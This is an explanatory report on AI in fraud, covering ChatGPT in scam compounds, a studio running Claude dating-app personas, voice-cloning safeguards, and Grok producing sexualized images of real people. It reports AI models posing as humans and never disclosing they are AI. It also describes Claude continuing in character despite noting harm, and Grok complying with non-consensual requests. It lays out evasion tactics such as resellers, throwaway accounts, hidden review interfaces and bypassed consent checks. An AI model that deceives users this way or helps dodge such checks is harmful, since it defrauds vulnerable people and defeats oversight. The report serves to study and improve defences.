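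Okindo used ChatGPT for whatever the script did not cover. It gave him American expressions, and when an agent asked about cryptocurrency or a local housing market, he copied the question into the chatbot and used the answer. He said many of the hundreds of workers in the room used the free version. A Burmese man who had worked in another compound said ChatGPT let him court dozens of people at once with poems and flirtatious messages. They would hardly have needed to trick the chatbot into any of this, since a request such as a question about house prices is harmless in itself.

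Reuters could not verify all of Okindo's account. An anti-trafficking group confirmed that he was among several Kenyans freed from compounds in 2025, and his story resembled those of about a dozen other forced workers.

Gressel and colleagues interviewed a larger group of 34 compound insiders from late 2024 into 2025, and all 34 reported using ChatGPT daily. The routine uses were polishing drafts, translating, and drafting replies from a pasted chat history. The researchers found their interviewees through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, so compounds that used no AI could be missing from the sample. Still, 34 out of 34 would be surprising if ChatGPT were rare in the industry.

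Thirty of the 34 interviewees said that workers had instructions to reach ChatGPT through VPNs, so regional limits would be a weak barrier. But managers, fearing surveillance by the Chinese government, also told workers to avoid Chinese models. A gang with that fear has fewer alternatives after an American company bans it.

### How OpenAI found the accounts

Refusal training can do little about an innocent-looking translation request, so stopping these operations depends mainly on account enforcement. OpenAI began investigating the Poipet network after a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI can read what a scammer asks ChatGPT to write, while WhatsApp can learn from recipients' complaints that someone is pestering strangers with investment offers.

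Other discoveries also began outside ChatGPT. A Cambodian network that OpenAI described in 2025 sent bulk texts to American phone numbers, and one happened to reach an OpenAI investigator. AP's *US tech powers global scam industry* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned three accounts that year based on information from reporters. OpenAI doesn't say how it found Date Bait or False Witness.

A tip shows that a company had not yet acted, but not that it never would have. If users at Poipet were already making forged passports and discussing escape attempts before WhatsApp contacted OpenAI, then OpenAI's own monitoring had missed strong evidence, or OpenAI had at least been slow to act on it. If those conversations came later, while investigators were already watching, they don't indicate a gap in monitoring. OpenAI gives no dates that would show which came first.

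OpenAI also doesn't say when any of the three networks began using ChatGPT, when it banned them, or how many accounts it banned. In the Poipet report, dated July 31, it says only that the bans came "earlier this year." The FBI warning about False Witness that OpenAI links to dates from August 2025, six months before OpenAI's report, so the scam was running by then. The scammers may have started using ChatGPT later, and OpenAI may have banned them well before it published.

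Without these dates, nobody can judge how well account enforcement worked. A network could have taken a week or a year to contact hundreds of targets. A ban after two days would have spared most of the people it hoped to reach, but after a year a ban might only have made the scammers open new accounts. OpenAI says that large scam centers very often try to restart after a disruption and change some habits to avoid detection. One told the model to leave out long dashes, which many people take as a sign of AI writing. OpenAI took steps to keep the Poipet network from returning but doesn't say what they were.

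Detection is harder when the scammers are not OpenAI's direct customers. The AP investigation describes Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man trafficked to a compound in Myanmar, where he used software that other companies had built on American AI models. Records he smuggled out show that he targeted about 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in a month.

In *Deceptive by Design*, Di Girolamo (2026) examined two sets of such software for C4ADS, a security nonprofit that worked with AP. KT Smart Translation handles more than 100 languages and includes ChatGPT as one of its four translation services. It also has a role-play chatbot built on GPT-4, which retains facts about a profession so that a worker can pass as an expert. The other set, 007TG, included CloudSeven, a program that monitored workers' screens. CloudSeven could use more than 20 American, French and Chinese models, so evidently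 not every supplier to the compounds avoided Chinese ones. A customer who lost access to one model could easily switch to another.

Di Girolamo mostly studied the programs' code and advertising, which show what the tools could do but not how often scammers used each feature. To OpenAI, traffic from hundreds of scam workers could look like it came from one translation company. If OpenAI recognized that such a company served scammers, a single ban could affect all of those workers.

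Di Girolamo proposes that AI companies check who their customers are before giving them API access. This would probably be more useful against KT, which claims to belong to a Singapore company that does not appear in the country's register. It might have done little against 007TG, whose likely operator was a real Singapore company that had a partnership with Alibaba Cloud. Di Girolamo also suggests that translation services track the volume and origin of requests. Honest exporters also send many messages in many languages, so volume alone would produce false alarms. High volume would be stronger evidence of misuse if the customer's owner was also hidden or a messaging service had sent a tip.

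### Whether AI only makes old scams faster

OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) concludes that scammers mostly fit AI into existing methods, and that every scam network OpenAI had banned that year used AI mainly for scale and efficiency. In Fox News' *OpenAI fights back as scammers use tech to grab cash and data*, Jack Stubbs, the company's lead scams investigator, calls the change "an evolution rather than a revolution" and says that basic translation is the most common misuse by scammers. The cases support his view of the methods, since fake lovers, fake lawyers, advance fees and forged passports are all much older than chatbots.

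OpenAI also argues that a scam's success depends heavily on how it reaches people, whatever the scammers use AI for. It says targeted ads seem to have been a key driver of engagement in Date Bait. The evidence for this argument is thinner. OpenAI points out that some AI-written posts in an influence operation drew tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch drew almost none. This shows that AI text doesn't guarantee an audience, but OpenAI doesn't compare these posts with ones that people wrote unaided. For Date Bait, it doesn't report how many men clicked on the ads or how many of them paid. It concedes that its evidence is too fragmentary to compare scams reliably.

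The two explanations also overlap, because translation helps scammers reach more people. Koorimannil's native language is Malayalam, and his targets included a pastry chef in Turkey and a port officer in Argentina. An ad or a text message can reach such people without AI, but someone then has to answer their replies. Older translation software could do some of this, and KT offered Google Translate and DeepL alongside ChatGPT. It is therefore unclear how much ChatGPT added, but the Burmese worker told Reuters that ChatGPT's release in 2022 had transformed his job.

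There is some evidence that AI could make a scammer more convincing as well as faster. Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers exchange messages for a week with two partners, one a human and the other an undisclosed AI system. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), and the humans persuaded 18% (about four). Volunteers also reported trusting the AI more.

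The human partners, however, had only six hours of training, while real scammers may have months of practice and violent bosses. The two partners also recommended different apps, and one app may have been more appealing. The volunteers had agreed to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas a real target can stop replying.

The experiment is small and has several weaknesses, but it is some evidence that AI can offer scammers more than efficiency. The insiders had not seen AI run a whole scam, and they said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than API access. Date Bait's receptionist was a partial step toward a fully automated romantic persona.

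### People who use ChatGPT to check for scams

OpenAI compares this misuse with how often people ask ChatGPT whether something is a scam. Its newsletter *Scam-Spotting and Stopping* reports around 15 million of these messages a month. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams "up to three times more often" than scammers used it for scams. The newsletter drops "up to" and instead describes three people protecting themselves for every attempt by a scammer.

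Counting people, attempts or messages would give different totals. If the ratio applies to messages, 15 million checks would imply at least 5 million scam-related messages a month, which is a lot of misuse. The true number could be higher, because translation for a scammer is easy to mistake for honest work. A scammer can send one message to thousands of people, while a check may protect only the person who asks.

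For every scam operation in its October 2025 report, OpenAI saw ChatGPT correctly identify the scam for other users, but OpenAI doesn't say how often the model gets this wrong. The people who most need this help may be the least likely to ask for it. In a survey of 1,034 American adults that the newsletter cites, 36% had used AI to help spot a scam, but only 16% of older people had. The FBI had warned that the fake law firms in False Witness were especially targeting the elderly.

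## A network of dating apps staffed by Claude personas

In 2026, a Chinese app studio had Claude chat with users of more than 20 dating apps while posing as thousands of people. In the scam compounds, by contrast, people held the conversations and ChatGPT helped them. The studio paid real people to step in only when a user wanted a video call. Anthropic described the dating-app case, which it calls GTG-15001, in its misuse report of September 10, 2026. The studio had built Claude into its own product and wrote Claude's instructions, and the users who talked to Claude didn't know they were using it.

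### How the apps worked

Anthropic counted more than 4,700 personas that talked to at least 25,000 people, mainly in the United States, over two weeks in April. Claude produced about 2.36 million messages in that time, an average of roughly two per second and no more than 94 per person.

The apps advertised their members as entirely human, but about three out of four profiles in a user's feed were Claude personas, and the rest were real people the studio had recruited as gig workers. Matching and messaging used up a quota, which users could refill by buying coins in the app. The software also invented likes and visitors. The studio earned money from the conversations, so the personas never had to ask users for money.

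Dating sites charged by the message before these apps did. Women who used the dating site AmoLatina told ICIJ (2026), a network of investigative journalists, that smooth-talking profiles had kept them paying for every text, emoji and video message. The obvious limit on such a business is how many replies its staff can write, and Claude largely removed it.

The gig workers did what Claude could not, such as appearing on live video or following a user back on social media. They were paid for each call, follow and message. When no worker was free, the software could play a recorded video. For messages, a small model from another company suggested three replies at a time, and the worker tapped one. If the worker didn't, Claude could answer automatically. So a user who had seen a real face on a call might still have been reading Claude's messages. 虎嗅网's *Anthropic报告揭示AI冒充真人* (2026), a Chinese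 analysis of the case, argues that this changes the cost of deception, because a few people can vouch for thousands of identities. Anthropic doesn't say whether workers ever appeared on video as one of Claude's personas or only under their own profiles.

The small model also rated the attractiveness of faces and screened photos and voice messages, and a third company's model made profile pictures. Each company could see only its own part of the operation, so one that received only requests for portraits would have had little reason to suspect fraud. The studio may have chosen the cheapest suitable model for each job, but the effect was much like task splitting.

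Nobody outside the studio knows how much money people lost. 凤凰网's *Anthropic披露AI相亲骗局* (2026), a Chinese news story, points out that Anthropic did not publish the losses, the people's ages or the studio's name, and that nobody has independently confirmed Anthropic's account. Some of the 25,000 people probably never bought any coins.

### Why Claude stayed in character

A developer who builds a product on a model writes standing instructions, called a system prompt, that accompany every request. Anthropic reports that with the studio's system prompt, Claude answered in character in effectively all of the sampled exchanges. Anthropic does not say how many exchanges it sampled or how it chose them.

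Anthropic's explanation is that the instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion service, and that neither the deception nor the payments were visible in any exchange. Many such services are honest. *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem* (Brigham, Qin and Kohno, 2026) identified 489 companion apps in Apple's and Google's stores, and BBC Science Focus' *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here’s what they said about their partners* describes people who knowingly have AI partners. An honest companion and a fraudulent one could send the same message but differ in what the reader believes, which in this case depended on advertising that Claude didn't receive.

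This explanation is mostly convincing, but it leaves out that the instructions also told the personas never to disclose that they were automated and to deflect requests for photos or video calls. An honest AI companion service might include the rule about disclosure too, since its users often want a character to stay in role. But people who think they are on a dating app have much more reason to ask in earnest whether they are talking to a human than people who signed up for an AI companion. Some users did become suspicious, and the studio's software kept track of them. If they told the persona about their doubts, the conversation contained evidence that this was no ordinary role-play.

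Anthropic's rules already prohibited what the studio was doing. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), which tracks changes in the policy, recorded a clause that spring against using Claude to convince people they are talking to a human. But no safeguard applied the clause to a conversation in which only one side knew the truth.

Claude had also helped build the apps. Code that invents likes, tracks suspicious users or hides features from app-store reviewers is much clearer evidence of fraud than a flirtatious message. Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude wrote those components or refused any of the work. If Claude wrote them, Anthropic had strong evidence of fraud on its own service, though it may have been in different accounts from the chats. The studio used resellers that hide who the real customer is and spread its traffic over many throwaway organizations, which would have made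 the code and the chats harder to connect.

### Conversations in which the reasoning identified harm

In a few of the sampled cases, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning before replying. In some of these cases, the user had told the persona about a serious illness or was in acute distress. Claude didn't refuse in these cases either, and continued to reply in character.

A lack of information cannot fully explain these cases. They look more like the competition between helpfulness and caution that Wei and colleagues described. GPT-5's phishing emails and some of the sales in Squire's furniture test followed the same pattern. In the dating apps, the pressure came from standing instructions, so it was present in every exchange without anyone having to plead. Developers can't build reliable products with a model unless it follows their instructions despite minor doubts, but a seriously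 ill person confiding in a partner who doesn't exist is reason for more than minor doubt.

But Anthropic doesn't quote the reasoning, and "harm" could mean several things. Claude may have suspected that the user was being deceived, or it may only have noticed that the user was unwell. If it only noticed that the user was unwell, a kind reply in character could have seemed best, and on an honest companion service it might have been. A bare refusal could also have hurt someone in acute distress. It would have been better to drop the persona, tell the user that they were talking to an AI, and suggest where to find help.

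The reasoning could also have helped Anthropic find the studio. If it identified harm in only one of every 100,000 messages, it would protect almost nobody directly, but 2.36 million messages would produce about 24 warnings in two weeks, all linked to similar instructions. An investigator could then have looked up the app and found that it promised human matches. Honest companion services would also set off warnings, since ill and lonely people use them, so a warning could justify a closer look but not an automatic ban. Anthropic doesn't say whether it monitors the reasoning in this way. It also doesn't say how it discovered the studio or how long the apps had been running, so it is impossible to tell how quickly it acted against the accounts.

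### What Anthropic knew in 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes an earlier case of the same kind, a Telegram bot that supplied romance scammers with text and images from several companies' models. The bot advertised Claude as the "high EQ model", meaning the most emotionally intelligent one. Scammers could ask the bot to compliment a target or write a reply for a particular stage of the scam, and it supported several languages for targets in the United States, Japan and Korea.

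Anthropic reported that the bot had more than 10,000 monthly users. FrankonFraud's *How Super-AI Has Become Scammers ChatGPT*, by the independent researcher whose lead Anthropic had followed, reports that the bot's channel had over 81,000 members, though many may have been inactive. FrankonFraud's *How ChatGPT Helps Scammers Execute Killer Fraud Schemes* gives a figure of over 131,000, but it is undated, so the figures don't show whether the channel kept growing after Anthropic's report.

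The dating network needed less human work than the bot. A scammer using the bot still had to find a target, request each message and send it, while the studio's personas held their conversations unattended. Anthropic says that the network also operated on a much larger scale, but it isn't certain that it deceived more people. The bot's users were presumably scammers, and if 10,000 of them had three targets each, they would have reached more people than the dating apps did in those two weeks.

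Anthropic could have learned from the bot that scammers valued Claude for its warmth, and that a single developer's product could conceal thousands of scammers. It might also have learned that its own monitoring could miss such a product, since the lead came from outside. Anthropic's report describes bans and new detection methods for several other cases, but not its response to the bot. Other companies had also built Claude into scam software, according to C4ADS (2026).

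In the same month, Gressel and colleagues gave Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta a more specific warning that a model would pretend to be human if a developer instructed it to. They had given Claude 3.7, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro the same persona and asked each model five questions, 20 times each. Some questions asked whether it was a bot, while others objected that deceiving people was unethical. None of the 300 answers disclosed that the persona was an AI. With no disclosures in 100 attempts, each model's true disclosure rate for these questions was probably below 3%.

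Chatbots used to be less reliable tools for scams. In 2023, the security company Sophos described a romance scam in which a message to the target included the words "As a language model, I don't have feelings". By 2025, Gressel and colleagues needed only a one-sentence instruction to keep their persona from revealing that it was an AI.

The studio's personas still stayed in character eight months after the warning. Any changes Anthropic had made in the meantime didn't cover this situation. Newer Claude models may admit to being an AI more often when someone asks directly, but Anthropic's account of the dating apps doesn't include what happened when users asked.

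### How well an AI persona wins trust

The AI partner in Gressel and colleagues' week-long experiment worked much like the studio's personas. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote its messages, and other software gave it a memory of earlier days and made its texting look human. The AI and the human partners followed the same seven-day plan, which the researchers based on real scammers' playbooks. Thirty-two people enrolled and 22 finished. Those who left gave reasons unrelated to the study, such as lack of time.

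At the end of the week, the volunteers filled in three standard questionnaires about each partner. The AI scored higher on overall trust (p = 0.007), meaning a gap this large would appear less than 1% of the time if people trusted both partners equally. The gap was clearest for emotional trust and weaker for reliability, where it could more easily have been chance (p = 0.076). One volunteer called the AI "a very good listener".

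The difference in obedience is less certain because the numbers are small: ten people (46%) obeyed the AI and four (18%) obeyed the human partners. The paper calls the difference significant, but whether it is depends on how many people installed both apps. Chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time if all four who obeyed the human also obeyed the AI, and about 18% of the time if none of them did.

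The study also found that volunteers sent 70 to 80% of their messages to the AI partner, which matters more for the dating apps because the studio needed users only to keep writing, not to install an app or invest their savings. The AI's warmth may only partly explain that share, since it also sent friendly check-ins after long silences. The volunteers could also write for free, while the studio's users had to pay once their quota ran out.

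After the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one. The researchers attribute this to hindsight bias, the tendency to see something as obvious once you know it. This bias could explain why the clues seemed clear afterwards, but not why the volunteers chose correctly, since guessing would have given about 11 right answers. It seems more likely that the clues were there all along and that the volunteers needed a reason to look for them. During the week, some had wondered whether the partner was an AI but accepted its excuses.

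### Which safeguards could have caught the studio

Filters that check single messages would have been little help, since they had already missed simulated romance scams. Gressel and colleagues propose monitoring whole conversations for ones that become intimate quickly and then turn to money. This might work against the compounds, where a worker eventually has to suggest an investment. It would probably have missed the dating apps, because the app charged users itself and the persona could stay affectionate without ever mentioning money.

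A stricter filter could block all romantic text, but that would affect many honest people. According to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Chatbots Hit The Dating Scene, Becoming The Lovelorn’s Modern-day Cyrano* (2026), the most common use of AI in dating is to draft messages to matches and interpret their replies. A narrower rule would allow such drafts but stop Claude from playing a romantic partner. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei warns against AI girlfriends and boyfriends*, quotes Anthropic's president saying Claude "can never be your manager or your therapist or your partner". If Anthropic enforced that as a rule for developers, honest companion services would have to use another company's model. The studio, which was already using two such models, could do the same.

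Analysis across conversations had a better chance. Thousands of personas that follow the same sequence of stages and avoid the same requests for video would stand out from ordinary chats, but not from an honest companion service, which may also create thousands of characters from one template. The most useful difference might be how often users ask whether they are talking to a real person, or try to arrange a meeting. To measure this, Anthropic would have to analyze intimate conversations, at least automatically, and users of honest services could reasonably object. TechRadar reported a survey by the companion company EVA AI in which 63% of 1,000 adults with AI partners said they had hidden the relationship for fear of being judged.

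Checking business customers would require reading fewer private messages. Anthropic could ask anyone who runs companion characters at scale to name the app and show how it tells users that they are talking to an AI. Honest companies would face some paperwork and perhaps a delayed launch, which would be hardest on small developers. The studio would have had to lie, and its own advertisements would have contradicted its answers. But it obtained most of its accounts through resellers, so a check on the registered customer might never have reached it. Anthropic has since updated its policy on identity checks, according to ThePrint's *Claude maker Anthropic to ask some users for govt-issued IDs* (2026), but a reseller could still supply a real person's ID.

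Apple and Google were in a better position to detect the deception because they could see the app's promises and its payment system. But the studio's apps showed a special interface during store review, and the studio could hide the link to outside payment companies until the review was over. It also varied the code of more than 20 apps so that the stores would not recognize them as related. Scammers had got past store review before. In 2023, Computer Weekly reported on two fraudulent investment apps that had probably done so by posing as something else.

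The stores could check apps again after approving them, using accounts that look like ordinary users'. An honest companion app would lose little from a second review, since it would behave the same way both times. The burden would fall mainly on the stores, which would have to check dating apps in general because the studio never described its products as AI companions. Anthropic shared its findings with Apple and Google but doesn't say whether they removed the apps.

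A disclosure rule would address the deception most directly. An older version of Anthropic's policy required businesses to tell users when they were interacting with an AI, but that relies on the developer being honest. Anthropic could also train Claude to admit that it is an AI whenever someone sincerely asks, regardless of its standing instructions. Suspicious users could then have found out by asking, and the experiment suggests that people recognize an AI fairly well once they have a reason to consider the possibility.

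Honest companion services would lose some immersion, particularly if Claude mistook a line in a story for a sincere question. Anthropic could limit this through trusted access, letting characters stay in role on services that have shown Anthropic they clearly tell users the characters are AI. The studio would have had to label its personas to qualify. It could still have intercepted sincere questions before they reached Claude, or sent them to a model more willing to stay in role, as long as its software recognized them in time.

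## Voice cloning and the use of real people's likenesses

The dating studio invented its personas, so Anthropic had nobody to ask for permission, but a cloned voice belongs to a real person. Voice-cloning software copies someone's voice from a short recording, sometimes only a few seconds long, and can then speak any text in that voice. People use it to dub films, narrate books and help those with disabilities. The recording alone doesn't show whether the speaker agreed to the cloning, but the company can ask for proof.

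### What each safeguard checks

The simplest safeguard is a consent statement, usually a box that users tick to declare that they have the right to clone the voice. Ticking the box doesn't verify that right, and a scammer has no reason to answer honestly, though the company can cite the false declaration when it bans a user.

Recorded proof of consent is stronger. The speaker reads out a script that is unlikely to exist in any earlier recording, and the software must confirm that the words match the script, that the voice matches the sample, and that a live person is speaking. A product that skips one of these steps may accept a recording of someone who never agreed to be cloned. But a strict check also excludes people who have already lost their voices and can't read a script, and they have one of the best reasons to want a clone.

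A blocklist compares each new voice sample with the voices of prominent people and refuses a match, so it doesn't depend on the user's honesty. ElevenLabs, a leading voice-cloning company, calls the blocked voices "no-go voices". Like a weapons classifier, the list covers only what its makers included. It might stop someone from cloning a president's voice, but it can't protect a private person whose voice is cloned to call their relatives.

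Some safeguards check the text instead of the voice, blocking phrases common in scams. A strict filter would also block some honest writers, since a frightened plea for bail money could be a line from a radio play. Newer tools convert a caller's speech into another voice during a live conversation, so there is no script to check in advance.

Watermarks and tracing can be used only after someone has made a clone. A watermark is a hidden signal in the audio that lets a detector identify which company's product made it. If the company has also kept payment details and records of what each account produced, it may be able to find the user. Both require a copy of the audio and someone who thinks to test it. A missing watermark doesn't prove that a voice is real, since another company's product may have made the audio.

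### Consumer Reports' test of six products

In March 2025 the nonprofit Consumer Reports published an assessment of six voice-cloning products. Its director of technology policy described the method to the US Senate in *Statement of Justin Brookman* (2025). The researchers chose free or cheap products with a range of safeguards, then tried to clone a colleague's voice from publicly available audio. They could do this easily with four of the products. The table combines Brookman's account with details from an NBC Miami news report.

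| Product | Proof of consent | Price of a custom clone | Customer details |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Declaration only | $5 | More than name and email |
| Speechify | Declaration only | Free | Name, email or both |
| PlayHT | Declaration only | Free | Name, email or both |
| Lovo | Declaration only | Free | Name, email or both |
| Resemble AI | Live recording | $1 | More than name and email |
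| Descript | Recorded consent statement | Free | Name, email or both |

Accounts of Descript's and Resemble's safeguards differ. Brookman says that both products required the customer to speak a specific phrase. NBC Miami describes Resemble's check as a live recording that Consumer Reports easily got around, and so counts five products with weak safeguards. NBC Miami calls Descript's check "somewhat effective", while IT Brew (2025) reports that Consumer Reports considered it easy to bypass. The number of failures therefore depends on whether a check that takes some effort to bypass counts as a failure.

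Descript had the best consent check but collected little information that would help trace a customer. ElevenLabs charged for cloning, which usually leaves a payment record, but relied on customers' own statements that they had consent. Only Resemble both checked for consent and required more than a name and email, but its consent check failed.

Consumer Reports tested one voice on products it had picked for their variety, so the results don't give a pass rate for the whole market. But a single test is enough to show the weakness of a checkbox, because it accepts a false declaration every time, while a chatbot's refusals vary by chance. The colleague had presumably agreed to the test, so the researchers' declarations may have been true, but the four companies had no way of knowing.

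The closest thing to a retest covers only Speechify, one of the six products. Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which the advocacy group prepared with UCLA law students, describes tests in which Speechify asked users to read a script aloud. The script added no protection, because Speechify accepted a recording that didn't match it and users could also avoid the step. In 2025, Consumer Reports had found that Speechify required only a declaration. Speechify may have added the script since then, or Consumer Reports may have used the route without it.

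Speechify also read the texts of several known scams aloud without a warning. It made users declare that they were not cloning celebrities or politicians, while its own blog advertised a "Barack Obama voice simulator". The Consumer Federation wants regulators to act against Speechify, so it has a reason to describe the product harshly, but a regulator could repeat most of these tests in an afternoon.

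Less is known about ElevenLabs. In April 2026 Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and VEED. In the letters, which the Joint Economic Committee (2026) published, she asked each company how many people had tried to clone a voice without consent, and how many of them it had stopped before the clone was made. She also asked ElevenLabs for the success rate of its blocked list. With those numbers, one could calculate something close to a pass rate.

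Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026) quotes ElevenLabs as saying it has "a comprehensive set of safeguards", including blocks on public figures' voices and automated and human review. The statement does not cover how often these safeguards work. The other three companies did not immediately respond.

### The robocall that imitated President Biden

In January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of residents received an automated call in which a copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote. According to Brookman, a political consultant and a magician made the fake audio with ElevenLabs. At a Senate hearing transcribed by Tech Policy Press, Senator Richard Blumenthal said that the magician had no particular computer skills and was previously known for world records in feats such as spoon bending.

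Investigators had unusual advantages in this case. They had many copies to study because the callers sent the same message to thousands of phones. Brookman cites an analysis by the audio security company Pindrop that identified the software. The magician spoke to reporters, and the consultant admitted organizing the calls. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined the consultant $6 million, and he also faced criminal charges.

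Because the product is known, the call is evidence about particular safeguards. Biden hadn't agreed to the use of his voice, so any consent check ElevenLabs had did not stop the magician. The blocked list failed if it already included the president, but if ElevenLabs added him later, the call shows only what could happen without that block. Tracing worked, but only after voters had heard the message.

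Other products were no better protected a few months later. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024) tested six popular tools, including ElevenLabs, and got convincing clones in 80% of cases. The testers tried to clone the voices of eight politicians, according to Michigan Public (2024). Politicians' voices are the easiest to put on a blocklist, which suggests that most of the tools had no blocklist or had one that worked badly.

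In 2026, the Consumer Federation used Speechify to clone Biden's voice and had the clone speak the same robocall message that had led to the prosecution. The well-known failure at ElevenLabs had not led Speechify to block even an exact repeat. Part of the reason may be that the FCC fined the person who ordered the calls and not the maker of the software. The test isn't evidence about ElevenLabs, which may well block Biden's voice now.

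### Cloned-daughter calls and other untraced cases

Most reports of cloned voices don't identify the product used. *Incident 1505* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms, describes a call to Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, in May 2026. Scammers told her they had kidnapped her daughter and played what she believed was her daughter's panicked voice. She wired $5,400 to Mexico. *Incident 1482* describes a similar case from March 2026, in which a man in Washington state wired $13,000 during a call that lasted about 30 hours.

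The Japanese version of the Martinez entry in the AI Incident Database, *インシデント 1505*, lists the alleged developers only as makers of deepfake and synthetic audio technology. The entry is based on one news report. The database has also had a category called *Unknown voice cloning technology*, with cases such as the calls in which scammers posed as Italy's defense minister and got nearly €1 million from a businessman.

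The scammers in Martinez may not have used AI. The OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Used in Fake Kidnapping Scam Leads to Financial Loss* (2026) says they did, but the OECD labels that summary as AI-generated, and the AI Incident Database says only that scammers "reportedly" used AI. Fake emergency calls are older than voice cloning, and a sobbing stranger on a bad line might fool a terrified parent. A 2025 study by Barrington, Cooper and Farid, which Hassan cites, found that people are poor at recognizing cloned voices. A victim's certainty about the voice is therefore weak evidence of how the scammers produced it.

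If the scammers did clone the daughter's voice, they may have used a service that only asked them to tick a box, defeated a recorded consent check, or run a program on their own computer that had no safeguards. The call can't show whether consent checks work, because any of these methods could have produced it, and the last would have been available even if every company's check were perfect. A list of blocked voices wouldn't have applied, since the daughter wasn't famous. A watermark could have helped only if somebody had recorded the call and the watermark had survived the phone line.

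Even a criminal case may not identify which voice-cloning tool was used. Hassan's letter describes a New York man who went to prison in 2025 for his part in taking about $20,000 from three New Hampshire families. The victims said they had heard AI copies of their relatives' voices, but the letter doesn't name a product. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, could check their own records for the cases they disclosed.

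These calls are better evidence about safeguards outside the AI product. In the Washington case, a bank manager and the police established that the daughter was safe before her father could send another $17,000. Brookman quotes a woman in Minnesota who checked a location app and saw that her daughter was at home, but also someone in New York who refused to believe a bank teller's warning because the voice was so convincing. None of these safeguards depends on which software the scammers used.

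### Grok's image editing before and after the restrictions

The case of Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is a better test of whether a repair lasts because the product was known, the company announced changes, and journalists then tested it again. Atherton dates the start of the incident to December 25, 2025, when Grok was making sexualized images of real adults and minors in replies on Musk's social network X.

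The first change came on January 9, 2026. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that Grok began to require a paid subscription for making and editing images on X, while the separate Grok app still made images for people who didn't pay. The restriction did not limit what subscribers could ask for. Fortune (2026) notes that payment details could in theory make abusers easier to identify, but experts, regulators and victims told the magazine that this was no solution.

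On January 14, X announced restrictions on the content itself to stop Grok from undressing images of real people, according to *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026). X blocked sexualized images in Grok's public posts and promised further limits in places where such images are illegal, but did not name those places.

Journalists soon found gaps in the fix for Grok's "undressing" images. *Elon Musk's Grok 'Undressing' Problem Isn't Fixed* reports that Grok's app and website still seemed able to produce them in tests by researchers, WIRED and other journalists, although some users said they no longer could. Quartz found that refusals depended on how a request described the clothing. So the fix generalized poorly both to new wording and to other products from the same company.

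Reuters ran the most systematic retest, which appears in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Nine reporters in the US and Britain gave Grok clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexualized or humiliating versions, saying that the people in the photos had not consented. Between January 14 and 16, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%). In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable. On January 27 and 28, Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests (67%).

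Chance could easily account for a drop of that size with so few requests, and the second batch may not have been as difficult as the first. xAI didn't say whether it had changed anything between the two rounds. Grok also may not have refused every request it failed to fulfill. It called only seven requests inappropriate. For others, it gave no answer, showed an error message or made images of different people.

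Reuters found that Grok's public account on X was no longer producing sexualized images at the same rate, so the restriction seems to have worked where X applied it. That probably spared many people from public humiliation, but users could still make an image with the chatbot and share it elsewhere. One reporter who made such images was in London, and creating them in Britain can lead to prosecution, so the promised regional limits either did not cover Britain or did not work there.

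Unlike the systems in most of the cases so far, Grok had all the information it needed to refuse. The reporters told it that the person had not agreed, and in 17 of the successful requests in the first round they also said that they wanted to degrade the person. A translator, by contrast, can't know that a friendly message is part of a scam, and a voice-cloning company may not know whether a speaker agreed.

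Reuters also gave the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined to make any images. This is close to a controlled comparison of the companies' safeguards. It shows that a company could have prevented this kind of misuse with the methods available at the time, so xAI's weaker result was at least partly due to what it chose to build or how carefully it tested it. Malwarebytes reports that xAI had called the original problem "isolated" and said it was urgently fixing "lapses in safeguards".

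These results come from journalists because regulators had not yet reached conclusions. The European Commission opened an investigation into X on January 26, and the British media regulator Ofcom told Reuters that its inquiry was continuing. Atherton lists two later incidents. In one, dated January 30, users on X asked Grok to reveal the hidden parts of photos of women and children in the Epstein files, and it reportedly generated images. This is a different kind of harm to real people's likenesses, and a rule about undressing might not cover it. In the other, a Pennsylvania man allegedly used Grok to make child sexual abuse material. The entry is dated April 2026, but he may have made the images before the restrictions.

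### Tools that anyone can run without safeguards

Nearly all of these safeguards depend on a company's control of its service. People who run an open-weight voice or image generator themselves can leave out consent checks and blocklists, and they can remove filters or watermarking that came with the software. Cloning also no longer takes much expertise. Hassan's letters cite a 2025 finding by security researchers at NCC Group that people with limited skills and money could get real-time voice-cloning tools.

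A scammer blocked by a hosted product can download another tool, so the value of safeguards on hosted products depends on how many scammers would switch. Suppose that 70% of cloned-voice scams used hosted products, that a good consent check stopped 90% of those, and that half of the blocked scammers moved to a downloaded model and succeeded. The check would still prevent about 32% of all the scams. If nine in ten switched and succeeded, it would prevent only about 6%. Nobody knows the real figures, largely because so few incident reports include the name of the tool.

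Brookman told the Senate that in the "vast majority" of the cases he described, scammers used commercially available tools and did not build their own. He is probably right that few scammers develop software. But he doesn't name a product in many of the cases, and a scammer who downloads a free model hasn't built a tool either, so his statement doesn't show how much of the misuse could be affected by safeguards on hosted services.

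The traced cases suggest that convenience affects how much misuse occurs. The magician behind the Biden robocall might have given up if ElevenLabs had refused, although the consultant could have hired someone more capable. Software for making sexual deepfakes was widely available long before the Grok incident, but the number on X surged when users could get an image by replying to a post. It fell after the restriction, even though the other software was still available. Reuters could not count images made privately, so some of the fall may reflect people making them privately instead.

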